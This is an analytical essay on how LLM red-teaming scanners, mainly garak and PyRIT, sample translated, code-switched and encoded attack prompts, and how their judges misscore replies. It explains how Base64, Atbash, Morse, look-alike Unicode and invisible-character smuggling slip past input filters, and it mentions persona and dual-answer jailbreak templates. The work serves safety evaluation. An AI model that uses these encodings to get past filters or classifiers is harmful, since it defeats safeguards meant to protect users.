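DeepL's own list of supported languages changes when the company adds languages, so *Retrieve supported languages by resource* tells developers to request the current list from the service instead of writing one into their programs. However the buff uses that list, an evaluator should record the language codes and the date of the run.

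Garak links to a 2023 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach for the idea behind the buff. Zhou and colleagues report that the paper found a success rate of about 79% for harmful requests translated into low-resource languages and sent to GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Zhou and colleagues believe that safety on translated requests has since improved. The figure also can't be used to predict the results of garak's buff, which may use other languages and another translator.

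The choice of languages can change the result because a model gives a harmful answer only if it both understands the request and complies with it. If *u* is the chance that it understands and *c* is the chance that it complies once it has understood, the failure rate is *u* × *c*. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Language | Understands (*u*) | Complies if it understands (*c*) | Failure rate |
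|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 98% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Moderately supported | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Barely supported | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |

In this example the danger is greatest in moderately supported languages, which the model understands fairly well but has had little safety training in. A newer model may understand the barely supported languages much better, and if its safety training doesn't improve as much, the greatest danger shifts to them. A tester using an old list of risky languages may then test the wrong ones. Commercial translation services also tend to be weakest in languages with little text, so the tool is least reliable in the languages the evaluator may most need to test.

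garak's *Translation Support* describes a feature, separate from the buff, that translates a probe's prompts and the keywords the detectors look for. The tester can use DeepL, Google Cloud Translation, NVIDIA's Riva or a model on their own computer. The local option loads translation models from a group in Helsinki by default. Two testers who both report running garak in Thai may have sent different strings, depending on the translator, so their reports should name it.

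A garak configuration holds only one target language and needs a translator for each direction, so testing ten languages takes ten configurations and 20 translators in total. According to garak, translation can add significant time to a run, and the feature depends heavily on English for detecting and splitting sentences. garak also has to translate replies back into English for the many ready-made classifiers that work only in that language.

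PyRIT uses a language model to translate prompts into whatever language the tester names, such as French in Microsoft's example. There is no fixed list of languages, so a tester could ask for Swiss German or Nigerian Pidgin. The quality of the translation depends on the language model, which may be poor in exactly the languages the tester wants to add.

Adding languages quickly increases the number of prompts needed. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent prompts with no failures. Doing this separately for 20 languages takes 5,980 prompts. Pooling the languages can hide a high failure rate in one of them, since a model that fails on 10% of requests in one language and on none in the other 19 has an average failure rate of only 0.5%.

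### What translation from English leaves out

Translation engines usually return standard spelling in the official script, but people often use romanised or mixed writing, as in these versions of the tree request.

| What someone might type | Kind of writing |
|---|---|
| Dime cómo talar un árbol | Standard Spanish |
| Decime cómo talar un árbol | Argentine Spanish |
| como corto un arbol | Spanish typed quickly, without accents |
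| ped kaise kaatein | Hindi in Latin letters |
| bhai ye ped cut kaise karu | Hindi and English mixed |

A tester who translates the English request into Spanish and Hindi will probably get standard Spanish and Hindi in Devanagari script. The other four rows are missing from this sample, although Spanish or Hindi speakers could easily read the ones in their language.

Microsoft's PyRIT catalogue includes ArabiziConverter, named after the practice of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits. The catalogue lists no equivalent for Hindi, Urdu or Greek, whose speakers also often type in Latin letters. Arabizi has no official spelling, and people use it mostly for dialect, so "how" might be "kif" in Beirut and "ezzay" in Cairo. A tester who machine-translates an English request into formal Arabic and then converts it to Latin letters gets text in a style that few people use in chat.

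RandomTranslationConverter goes much further from ordinary writing by translating each word of the prompt separately into a random language. It could turn the tree request into "Sag moi cómo att taglia alas um ağaç". With 20 languages, this eight-word request has 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible versions, but hardly anyone writes like this. Translating "cut" and "down" separately also loses the meaning of "cut down".

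People who mix languages usually follow rules. The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton proposed in 1993 that one language supplies the grammar of the sentence and the other supplies words or phrases that fit into it. The code-switching program in the five-form study follows this theory. Its output is closer to real mixing than random translation is, but it only puts Chinese noun phrases into English sentences. Chinese sentences with English words would be equally natural, and probably more common among people whose first language is Chinese.

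Even a correct translation can sound foreign if it follows English word order, translates an idiom literally or addresses the reader too formally. A model trained mostly on native text could react to such wording, just as native speakers notice it. Nobody can tell in advance whether this makes a refusal more or less likely, so results from translated prompts may not hold for prompts written by native speakers.

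*Requests with no English original.* *The Art of Asking* (2025), a paper on producing training data in many languages, observes that machine-translated prompts keep the artifacts, biases and range of topics of their English originals. The limitation on topics follows directly from how translation works. If *T* is a translator and *P*(*x*) is the probability of picking the English prompt *x*, then the probability of a translated prompt *y* is

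$$P_T(y) = \sum_{x:\,T(x)=y} P(x)$$

A tool that translates a fixed list of English prompts can't sample a request that has no English counterpart on the list, however good the translator is and however many languages are added. For example, someone in Germany might ask which local office has to approve felling a protected tree, and a list of English requests about trees is unlikely to include that. In safety testing, the missing requests could concern a fraud that exploits one country's payment system, a rumour about a local minority, or an insult that is harmless when translated literally.

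*The Art of Asking* proposes making prompts more natural and better suited to their setting before using them to generate training data. An evaluator could do the same with test prompts. But if a language model makes the changes, it may soften harmful requests or impose its own style, so its output needs the same intent check as a paraphraser's.

The alternative is to pay native speakers to write requests from scratch, which is slow and expensive and makes languages harder to compare. If a model fails on 4% of prompts by Kenyan writers and 2% of prompts by Korean writers, the cause could be the language or the difference in what the writers asked for. Translated prompts are better for measuring the effect of language because they keep the request constant, but native prompts are better for finding out what goes wrong in a particular place. An evaluator who can afford both should report their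 results separately. If the budget covers only translations, a native speaker can still correct the wording, though this doesn't change the choice of topics.

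## How well do the tools sample encodings, and what do encoded prompts measure?

Testers can look up how many people speak each language they add to a test, but no comparable figures exist for encodings, because anyone can invent a new one. The tools garak and PyRIT mostly offer well-known encodings. Results from encoded prompts are also hard to interpret, since a model that can't read Morse code will never answer a harmful request written in it.

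### Five families of encodings

Most of the encodings in the two tools belong to one of five families. The largest consists of byte encodings. A computer stores text as bytes of eight bits each, and a byte encoding regroups the bits and writes each group as a character. Base64 uses groups of six bits. The word "cut" is 24 bits long, which gives four groups:

$$011000\;\;110111\;\;010101\;\;110100$$

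Base64 splits the 24 bits of the word "cut" into four groups of six. These groups are the numbers 24, 55, 21 and 52, which Base64 writes as "Y3V0". Hex uses groups of four bits, Base32 groups of five, and Ecoji groups of ten, with one emoji for each group. The methods are so similar that GNU's *basenc*, a command-line program, handles several of them.

Letter substitutions, such as ROT13 and Atbash, replace each letter with another. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z. Symbol alphabets such as Morse, Braille and the NATO alphabet ("Tango, Echo, Lima") write each letter as a sign or a word. Another family uses Unicode, the standard character set for the world's scripts, which includes characters that look like Latin letters and others that are invisible. The last family, which includes leetspeak, adds noise to the text.

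| Family | Example | The tree request |
|---|---|---|
| Byte encoding | Hex | 54656c6c206d6520686f7720746f2063757420646f776e20612074726565 |
| Letter substitution | Atbash | Gvoo nv sld gl xfg wldm z givv |
| Symbol alphabet | Morse | - . .-.. .-.. / -- . / .... --- .-- / - --- / -.-. ..- - / -.. --- .-- -. / .- / - .-. . . |
| Look-alike Unicode | Cyrillic а, е and о | Tеll mе hоw tо cut dоwn а trее |
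| Noise | Leetspeak | T3ll m3 h0w t0 cut d0wn 4 tr33 |

A person can read the last two rows at a glance. The Atbash version keeps the spaces and word lengths, so a patient puzzle solver could decode it, but hardly anyone can read hex without a computer.

A filter that searches for "cut down a tree" finds the phrase in none of the rows. A search for "cut" alone finds the word in the last two, where the substitutions happen to leave it intact. Developers can make a filter undo a disguise before searching, but each disguise needs its own rule. Searching the encoded text directly is also awkward. In Base64, "cut" becomes "Y3V0" at the start of a string, but if a space comes first, the result begins "IGN1" because the space shifts how the bits are grouped.

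Whether a person can read a prompt is a poor guide to whether a model can. The small open models in Maddula's tests often misunderstood look-alike digits and emojis. Conversely, garak's *Ascii Smuggling* describes probes that hide text in invisible characters, such as Unicode tags, after an emoji. A person sees only the emoji, while the model may receive a whole sentence. According to garak, some models decode such text and others don't.

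garak's encoding tests and PyRIT's ready-made encoding scenario both omit look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. garak puts these in a separate "smuggling" module, and Microsoft lists PyRIT converters for both.

### A sample of famous codes

Any rule that two parties share can serve as an encoding, whether it uses page and line numbers in a particular novel or their own names for things. Even the simplest family, rearrangements of the alphabet, has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, members, and the encoding scenario uses two of them, ROT13 and Atbash. Without a complete list of encodings, nobody can draw a random sample from them or state what percentage a test covers.

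The tools therefore sample well-known encodings. In *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, Florian Hartmann suggests that models learn to read Base64 because many web pages contain it and knowing it helps them predict the text there. If he is right, models read well-known encodings best, but developers are also most likely to have prepared for them. Better reading raises the failure rate on these encodings and preparation lowers it, so an evaluator can't tell whether an obscure encoding would be more or less dangerous.

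The number of encodings also overstates their variety. PyRIT's scenario has 17 encodings, which expand to 21 converter settings, according to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.garak.encoding*.

| Family | Encodings in the scenario | Number | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte encodings | Base64, Base32, Base16, hex, ASCII85, Base2048, uuencode, quoted-printable, Ecoji | 9 | 13 |
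| Letter substitutions | ROT13, Atbash | 2 | 2 |
| Symbol alphabets | Morse, Braille, NATO | 3 | 3 |
| Invisible Unicode | ASCII smuggler | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | Leetspeak, Zalgo (letters buried in accents) | 2 | 2 |

Base16 and hex are the same encoding, except that one normally uses capital letters. Base64 has four settings, and for the tree request all four give the same 40 characters, apart from a possible line break at the end. The URL-safe setting changes only two of the 64 characters, and plain English text produces those two only when a question mark or a rare symbol is in a certain position.

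Byte encodings make up 13 of the 21 settings, so they dominate any overall average. A model that failed all 13 and no others would have a failure rate of 62%, while a model that failed only the other eight would have a rate of 38%. If results for the nine byte encodings had an average correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests under the formula for effective sample size.

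The true correlation is unknown and may be lower. A model trained on thousands of web pages containing Base64 may have been trained on very few containing Base2048, even though the two encodings work similarly. An evaluator can measure the correlation by listing which requests fail under which encoding, and should report a separate rate for each family.

### PyRIT's encoding scenario and its sample run

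The scenario's default payloads are slurs and malicious web code, the same as in garak's encoding probes. It sends each encoded payload once by itself and once in each of four templates, which Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.AskToDecodeConverter* credits to garak. Each template prompts the model to decode the text or explain what it means. With 21 settings and five versions of each, one seed produces 105 encoded prompts. The scenario tests each encoding separately and doesn't allow chains.

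Microsoft's *pyrit.score.DecodingScorer* describes counting an attempt as successful if the reply contains the original text, the text as sent, or the decoded text. A model that only echoes a bare Base64 string can therefore count as having failed.

Microsoft's documentation shows a sample run with GPT-4o, now an old model. The run used only Base64 and a limit of one slur.

| Prompt | Results | Success rate |
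|---|---|---|
| Baseline (not encoded) | 1 | 100% |
| Base64 | 20 | 90% |

The 20 results come from four Base64 settings, five versions of the prompt and one seed. GPT-4o also repeated the content when it was unencoded, so the run contains no evidence that the encoding caused the failures. Someone who saw only the second row might miss this and conclude that Base64 gets past the model's safeguards nine times out of ten.

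Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* recommends baselines for calculating "attack lift", the improvement over the unmodified prompts. Here the lift is 90 − 100 = −10 percentage points, but the run is far too small to show that Base64 made the model even slightly safer. The unmodified baseline is one success in one attempt, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The 20 Base64 results would give an interval from 68% to 99% if they were independent, but they amount to about five different prompts sent four times each.

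The two rows may not concern the same slur. The run's summary lists two unique objectives, although the limit was one. In another of Microsoft's examples, with a limit of two requests, the baseline and Base64 have two results each, and the summary lists four unique objectives. PyRIT apparently drew a new random selection for each row. With many seeds, differences between the selections would average out, but in a small test they can outweigh the effect of the encoding. Evaluators should give PyRIT a fixed list of seeds and check that the number of unique objectives matches the number of seeds.

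The baseline also lacks the instruction to decode, so it differs from most of the encoded prompts in two ways. A closer comparison would put the plain text into similar templates and ask the model to repeat or explain it.

The example with four objectives used requests from HarmBench instead of slurs, and counted any non-refusal as a success. GPT-4o refused all four requests, two in plain English and two in Base64. Four requests are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows why a report shouldn't present a 90% success rate at eliciting a slur as a 90% success rate for harmful requests. The intent versions of garak's encoding probes avoid this confusion.

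### Unable to read it, or unwilling to answer

Even with a perfectly matched baseline, a safe reply to an encoded prompt can mean either that the model didn't understand the request or that it refused, as with prompts in different languages.

| | Would refuse the request if it understood | Would comply if it understood |
|---|---|---|
| Can decode | Refuses, and is safe for the right reason | Gives a harmful answer |
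| Can't decode | Looks safe | Looks safe |

An encoded test can't distinguish the two cells in the bottom row. A model with no safety training would get a perfect score if it couldn't read the encoding. If a later version decoded better, the measured failure rate would rise even though the model's willingness to help hadn't changed.

Many models fall between the rows because they decode only part of the text. Such a model might read "cut down a tree" as "cut down a three" and reply with a confused remark about numbers. It might also guess the topic correctly and give an answer that sounds harmful but is too garbled to use. A judge that scores replies by tone would count that garbled answer as a safety failure, while one that looks for usable content would not.

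### What is known about decoding ability

Garak's introduction contains an early example of this problem. It compares the results of garak's encoding probes on a GPT-3 variant and on ChatGPT, the newer model, which was "much more susceptible". This is likely because ChatGPT was better at decoding the payload, which a model has to do before it can repeat it, but the comparison doesn't separate this from changes in safety training.

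*Base64Bench*, published online in 2025, measured decoding directly. It used 1,700 harmless strings of 34 types, including common words, made-up passwords and long random sequences. Each model had to encode every string in Base64 and decode its Base64 version, without tools or written reasoning.

| Model | Exactly right (%) | At least 95% similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.9 | 91.6 |
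| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 65.8 | not stated |

Similarity here depends on how many characters someone would have to change to correct the answer. A 30-character request with one wrong letter is about 97% similar to the original, and a reader would usually still understand it.

Larger models were generally more accurate. Models with 8 billion parameters were almost useless overall, and those with about 17 billion began to succeed. Accuracy also depended strongly on the content. All except the very smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words, web addresses and error messages, but no model could encode the longest random strings. Most models were better at decoding than at encoding. A harmful request in ordinary English resembles the easy strings more than the random ones, so the overall scores probably understate how well these models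 would decode one.

All three are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which probably decode better. A model with a programming tool can also decode Base64 perfectly by running one line of code, so a test of the model without tools may underestimate what a product with tools can read.

There is less evidence on refusals. A record in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 252 of 256 tests with garak's Base64 probe. A looser garak detector, which also looks for partial decodings, found five failed tests instead of four, so few of the passes were partial decodings. The other passes could be refusals, unrelated replies or complete failures to decode. The record doesn't distinguish between these, and only refusals would be evidence of a safeguard.

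Misunderstood prompts can account for much of a low failure rate, as they did with Maddula's small models, but no study appears to have measured both decoding and refusal in the same models across a wide range of ability. It is therefore unclear whether encoded requests become more or less dangerous as models improve.

### A matched harmless control

The remedy is to test decoding with harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the request "Tell me how to fell my neighbour's tree in secret", the control could be "Tell me how to fell my neighbour's tree in spring". In Base64 both are 68 characters long and differ only near the end, so a model that can read one can probably read the other. The tester sends both in the same encoding and template, and checks whether the reply to the control answers the question.

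If *u* is the share of controls that the model answers correctly and *f* is the share of encoded harmful requests that it answers harmfully, then its rate of compliance once it has understood a request is roughly

$$c \approx \frac{f}{u}$$

In this invented example, the correction reverses the ranking of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Controls answered correctly (*u*) | 20% | 90% |
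| Harmful requests answered (*f*) | 2% | 4.5% |
| Estimated compliance after decoding (*c*) | 10% | 5% |

Model A looks safer only because it can't decode most of the prompts. If its decoding improves and nothing else changes, its failure rate could approach 10%.

The estimate is rough when *u* is small. If Model A's 2% came from two failures in 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would be about 0.2% to 7%. Dividing by 0.2 gives a range of 1% to 35% for *c*, even before counting the uncertainty in *u*. An evaluator who finds that a model reads only a fifth of the controls should report that the test was uninformative about refusals, not that a low failure rate is a sign of safety.

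The formula also assumes that a model answers every control it can read, but models sometimes refuse harmless text because it looks suspicious. *Base64Bench* had to leave out Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off output filters too often, even though the test's developer had altered the imitation passwords to look less like real ones. Counting such refusals as failures to decode would make *u* too low and *c* too high. They need their own category because the encoding or the look of the data triggers them, whatever the request.

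To learn whether the encoding itself changes a model's behaviour, the tester also needs to run both requests in each pair in plain English. For 370 pairs, that takes 740 plain prompts as a shared baseline, plus 740 prompts for each encoding. Testing one encoding from each of the five families would take 4,440 prompts in total. This is a better use of prompts than running only the harmful requests through all 21 of PyRIT's settings, which would take 7,770 without showing what the model could read.

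### The model, or the filter in front of it

Many commercial systems run prompts through an input filter, which may be a list of forbidden phrases or a smaller classifier, and can block them before they reach the model. An output filter may also check the reply. garak describes its encoding probes as attempts to get around input filtering. Testers can run garak against a whole product, so a result may reflect the filter more than the model.

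With an input filter, a harmful answer requires the prompt to get past the filter, the model to understand it, and the model to comply. The chance of failure is the product of the three probabilities. These invented figures show how the parts can change in different directions:

| | Plain English | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the filter | 5% | 90% |
| Model understands | 100% | 80% |
| Model complies if it understands | 10% | 5% |
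| System fails | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The system fails about seven times as often when requests are in Base64, although the model itself is more cautious with Base64 prompts. Retraining the model would be a poor response, because the weakness is in the filter. Making the filter decode Base64 would improve the system's score, but it would not help anyone running the same model without the filter.

PyRIT's refusal scorer doesn't distinguish responses blocked by a filter from refusals by the model. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* explains that when a filter blocks a response completely, the scorer records a refusal without using a language model to judge it. A partially blocked response still contains text, so a language model judges it as usual. Combining blocks and refusals is reasonable when measuring whether the product as a whole gave a harmful answer. An evaluator who wants to describe the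 model has to count blocked responses separately, or test without the filter if the provider allows it. Evaluators can also test the filter alone by running it on the same encoded strings.

String-based tools are also limited because they don't control the tokenizer, the software that divides a system's text into tokens. A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common English word, but it may have none for a Braille character, in which case many tokenizers use the character's individual bytes. Each Braille character takes three bytes, so the 23 letters of the tree request could become 69 tokens, compared with about eight in plain English. Another model may split the same string differently, so two models given identical prompts from PyRIT don't necessarily process identical input.

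Providers can also clean up text before it reaches the tokenizer. If the software converts look-alike letters to ordinary ones, the model receives plain English and the request is no longer disguised. If it deletes invisible characters attached to an emoji, the model receives only the emoji, and its harmless reply is not evidence that it refused. The tester's log contains the string as sent, so the tester can't detect either change from it. A simple check is to hide a harmless question in the same invisible characters, because a correct answer shows that the hidden text reached the model.

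## How often is the response scored wrongly?

A person or a program has to judge whether each reply was a failure. An attack success rate counts the attempts "deemed successful", as Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) put it in *When Scanners Lie*, so it depends on the judge as well as on the model. Researchers who compared judges with human labels found error rates from a few per cent to 37% in the worst case. If a model seldom fails, errors of this size can produce most of its reported failures.

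### Four kinds of judge

The table treats the tree request as if it were harmful and gives invented examples of how each kind of judge could go wrong.

| Judge | Harmless reply counted as a failure | Harmful reply missed |
|---|---|---|
| String match for English refusals | "No puedo ayudarte con eso" | "Sorry to hear about your tree. First, cut a notch..." |
| Trained classifier | A refusal unlike those in its training data | Instructions in an unfamiliar language or style |
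| Language model | A grim remark about chainsaws, with no instructions | Full instructions between two polite warnings |
| Person | Confident nonsense that a non-expert believes | Instructions in Morse code |

String matching works well when the tester knows exactly what a failure looks like, such as a reply containing a password that the model had to keep secret. It works badly for open-ended requests. One of the detectors in garak looks for phrases typical of ChatGPT's refusals and counts every reply without one as a failure. If a model receives garbled text and answers "This looks like a string of random letters", that detector reports a failure. A transformation can therefore seem dangerous just because it makes the request unintelligible to the model.

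Other string rules undercount unsafe replies. In Zhou and colleagues' five-form study, a string matcher labelled under 1% of the replies unsafe, while the main judge, Claude, labelled between 4.3% and 20.0% unsafe, depending on the model and the form.

garak now also includes a classifier for refusals, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It can recognise refusals that aren't on any list of phrases, but it works only in English, and it still answers the question of whether the model refused, not whether the reply was harmful.

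PyRIT's developers started with string matching too, for example by searching replies for "Sorry". *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that they then switched to language models as judges and found new kinds of error. The judges sometimes flagged replies that were off-topic or that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and they missed some harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words.

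Human graders also make mistakes, especially outside their own field. RAND, an American research organisation, tested automated grading on several datasets, including HarmBench. In several cases, a language model with a single rubric (a written scoring guide) was at least as accurate as human graders without expertise, and it did better than more complex automated methods. Human judgement is therefore a good reference only if the grader knows the subject and can read the reply.

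### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (October 2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing code-writing models. They sent about 5,000 prompts to Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and checked the tools' verdicts against these labels.

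garak's string matching had the largest error, a margin of 26% for one category of prompts on Command R, which the researchers equate to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The success rate that garak reported for this category was 23%, so the margin of error was larger than the result itself. CyberSecEval had the same problem with insecure code from Command R, where it reported a success rate of 10% with a margin of 19%.

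Some of the errors came from small details of punctuation or wording. In one garak test, the model had to adopt a persona and start its reply with the persona's name and a colon. In a harmless equivalent, a model told to begin with "LUMBERJACK:" might write "LUMBERJACK here! I'm ready to help." The detector would find no colon and record the attack as a failure. In Giskard, a rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply that expressed willingness to produce unethical content.

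The judges based on language models made less predictable mistakes. One attack asked for two answers side by side, a normal one and an unrestricted one. The model refused in the first and complied in the second. PyRIT's judge recognised the harmful information but rated the whole reply safe, on the grounds that any refusal was enough. In another case, a language model in Giskard invented a requirement that replies include a way for users to report problems. Giskard then marked the tested model's refusal to help with hacking as a failure because it didn't include one.

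Brokman and colleagues conclude that PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on language models, had the most reliable judges. Their figures support this, but PyRIT's lead over Giskard is doubtful. Several of PyRIT's margins are implausibly small, such as 0.01% for a category with 120 labelled prompts, where a single error would give 0.8%. If the researchers mistakenly added a percent sign to proportions, PyRIT's average margin would rise from about 8% to 12%, slightly above Giskard's.

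The study also left out every reply whose outcome was unclear. This made the labels more reliable but removed the hardest cases, so the tools' error rates across all replies were probably higher. The reported rates describe the late 2024 versions of the four tools, all of which have changed since.

### What garak and PyRIT measure now

Both projects now check their judges against labelled replies. Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred examples for PyRIT. In a copy from May 2026, Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for the five highest-ranked of ten tested configurations. The configuration at the top of the list uses GPT-4o to detect refusals and counts everything else as a success for the attacker. Its published percentages imply these counts for 395 replies:

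| | Human label: attack succeeded | Human label: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: succeeded | 183 | 58 |
| Scorer: failed | 8 | 146 |

The common measures of a judge all come from such a table. Accuracy is the share of all replies that the judge labels correctly, here 329 of 395, or 83%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, 183 of 241, or 76%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, 183 of 191, or 96%. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes, 146 of 204, or 72%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

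$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.85$$

Microsoft doesn't list specificity, the share of harmless replies correctly left unflagged, although it matters most when failures are rare. The leading scorer, which is based on refusals, wrongly flags 28% of harmless replies, probably because many replies neither refuse nor help. Another configuration uses GPT-4o to judge directly whether the attacker achieved the objective. It catches 70% of the real failures and wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies, but it ranks lower because its F1 score is lower, at 0.78.

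PyRIT also has scorers that rate how severe a reply is, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.16 for violence, while a similar scorer's differed by 0.34 for software exploits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for violence and 0.49 for exploits. Microsoft classes anything below 0.6 as weak. A judge's accuracy on one subject may therefore not carry over to another.

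These measurements apply only to the exact configuration that Microsoft tested. PyRIT stores them under a code computed from the scorer's instructions, model, temperature and other settings. Some scorers have no results. Microsoft notes that nobody has yet run an official evaluation of the scorer in the sample run of the encoding scenario.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how garak's developers test its detectors. They report precision, recall and F1, and add a confidence interval if there are at least 50 labelled replies. They rank detectors by F1 and call anything above 0.8 "excellent", though a detector with a precision and recall of 0.81 still misses about one failure in five. Some of the labels come from language models instead of people, so a detector can score well by making the same mistakes as those models. The numbers printed in the documentation only illustrate the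 file format. Results for each evaluated detector are in a data file that comes with garak.

garak can use these results in its reports. According to garak's *Reporting*, the confidence interval for an attack success rate takes account of the detector's sensitivity and specificity if they are available. Otherwise it assumes a perfect detector, and the interval is too narrow.

### Judges in two research studies

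Doumbouya and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for h4rm3l and compared its labels with human labels on 122 replies. Its accuracy was 78%, and for harmful replies it had 72% precision and 76% recall. Individual humans did better, with 93% accuracy, 91% precision and 87% recall. But they were scored against their own consensus, and some replies had only one annotator, who automatically agreed with it. The human figures are therefore somewhat too high.

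The study doesn't report specificity. The sampling method suggests that about a third of the 122 replies were harmful. If so, a precision of 72% and a recall of 76% imply a specificity of about 85%.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of replies on which two judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

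The correction matters because most replies are safe. The researchers had GPT-4o re-score 250 of the replies that Claude had judged. The two models agreed on 95.2% of them, which looks excellent. But one called 21 replies unsafe and the other 19, so chance alone would produce about 85.3% agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.952 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.67$$

The same figures imply that 26 replies were called unsafe by at least one model, but only 14 by both. The models therefore agreed on only about half of the replies that matter to a safety test.

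Claude agreed better with a human annotator, with a kappa for unsafe replies of 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in mixed text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judge is about equally reliable in all three forms, but the samples of 75 English replies and 55 in each of the other forms, all labelled by one person, are too small to establish this. If half the replies in each sample were unsafe, Claude and the annotator disagreed on about three English replies and about five in each of the other forms, so changing a few labels could remove the gap between English and the other forms or double it.

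### Rare failures

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.76, like h4rm3l's, and a specificity of 0.85, and a tester uses it on a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time. Among 1,000 replies, 10 are harmful and the judge flags about 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 990, or about 148. The report then gives a failure rate of about 16%:

$$0.01 \times 0.76 + 0.99 \times 0.15 \approx 0.156$$

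Only about 5% of the flagged replies are real failures, although h4rm3l's judge had a precision of 72% in its own test. Precision depends on how common failures are, so a figure from a sample with many harmful replies doesn't apply to a scan with few.

The same effect can reverse a ranking by F1. At a true failure rate of 1%, PyRIT's top scorer by F1 would give a rate of about 29%, and the scorer that uses a direct question about the objective would give 9%. The first scorer has the higher F1 because nearly half of Microsoft's test replies were successful attacks.

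If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.156 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.85 − 1), or about 1%. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the tester assumes 0.86, the formula gives 2.6%, and if the tester assumes 0.84, it gives a negative rate. When failures are rare, a tester can use the formula to show that a reported 16% is mostly false alarms, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from zero.

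False alarms also accumulate when a tester looks for at least one failure among several replies. garak reports hit@k, the average chance that at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a failure, and includes hit@5 by default. If a judge flags 15% of harmless replies as failures and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model gets a hit@5 of 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Errors on similar replies tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 15%.

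The union rate in the five-form study has the same weakness, though its judge, Claude, was clearly better than this. Claude marked only 4.3% of GPT-4o's replies to mixed-language prompts as unsafe, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one harmless reply in 20 there. But if it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless replies in each of the four variants, and the errors were independent, about 3.9% of requests would look newly unsafe. The study's figures were 5.4% to 13.0%, so false alarms could explain a substantial part of the lower ones. Resending the original prompts doesn't rule this out, because it can't reveal errors that occur only with other forms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the comparison with human labels to address it.

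### Errors that vary with the form

The correction formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same whatever form the request takes. In an invented example, a tester measures the judge's sensitivity as 0.90 and its specificity as 0.95 in English, then uses those figures to correct the results for every form.

| Form | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Reported rate | Rate after English correction |
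|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Thai | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2% | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Morse | 0.10 | 0.99 | 20% | 2.8% | −2.6% |

The model is equally safe in English and Thai, but the corrected figures make Thai look nine times as dangerous as English. When requests are in Morse, the model replies in code that the judge can't decode, so Morse appears to be the safest of the three forms although it is the most dangerous. Averaging the three forms before applying the correction would hide both errors.

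There is evidence that rewording a response can by itself change a judge's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's replies. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The second score was below the threshold of 0.5, so the model labelled that refusal unsafe.

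The researchers tested six guard models from three families. They generated replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset on toxic language, and had a language model paraphrase each reply. They then counted how often a guard model gave at least one paraphrase a different label from the original reply.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Confidently safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
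| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 |

Rewording a reply rarely changed its label when the guard models had confidently labelled it safe. But when they had confidently labelled it unsafe, rewording changed the label in 36% to 75% of cases. These percentages probably come from only a handful of replies, since small samples tend to produce exact values such as 50% and 75%. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some may be milder than the originals. The study is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

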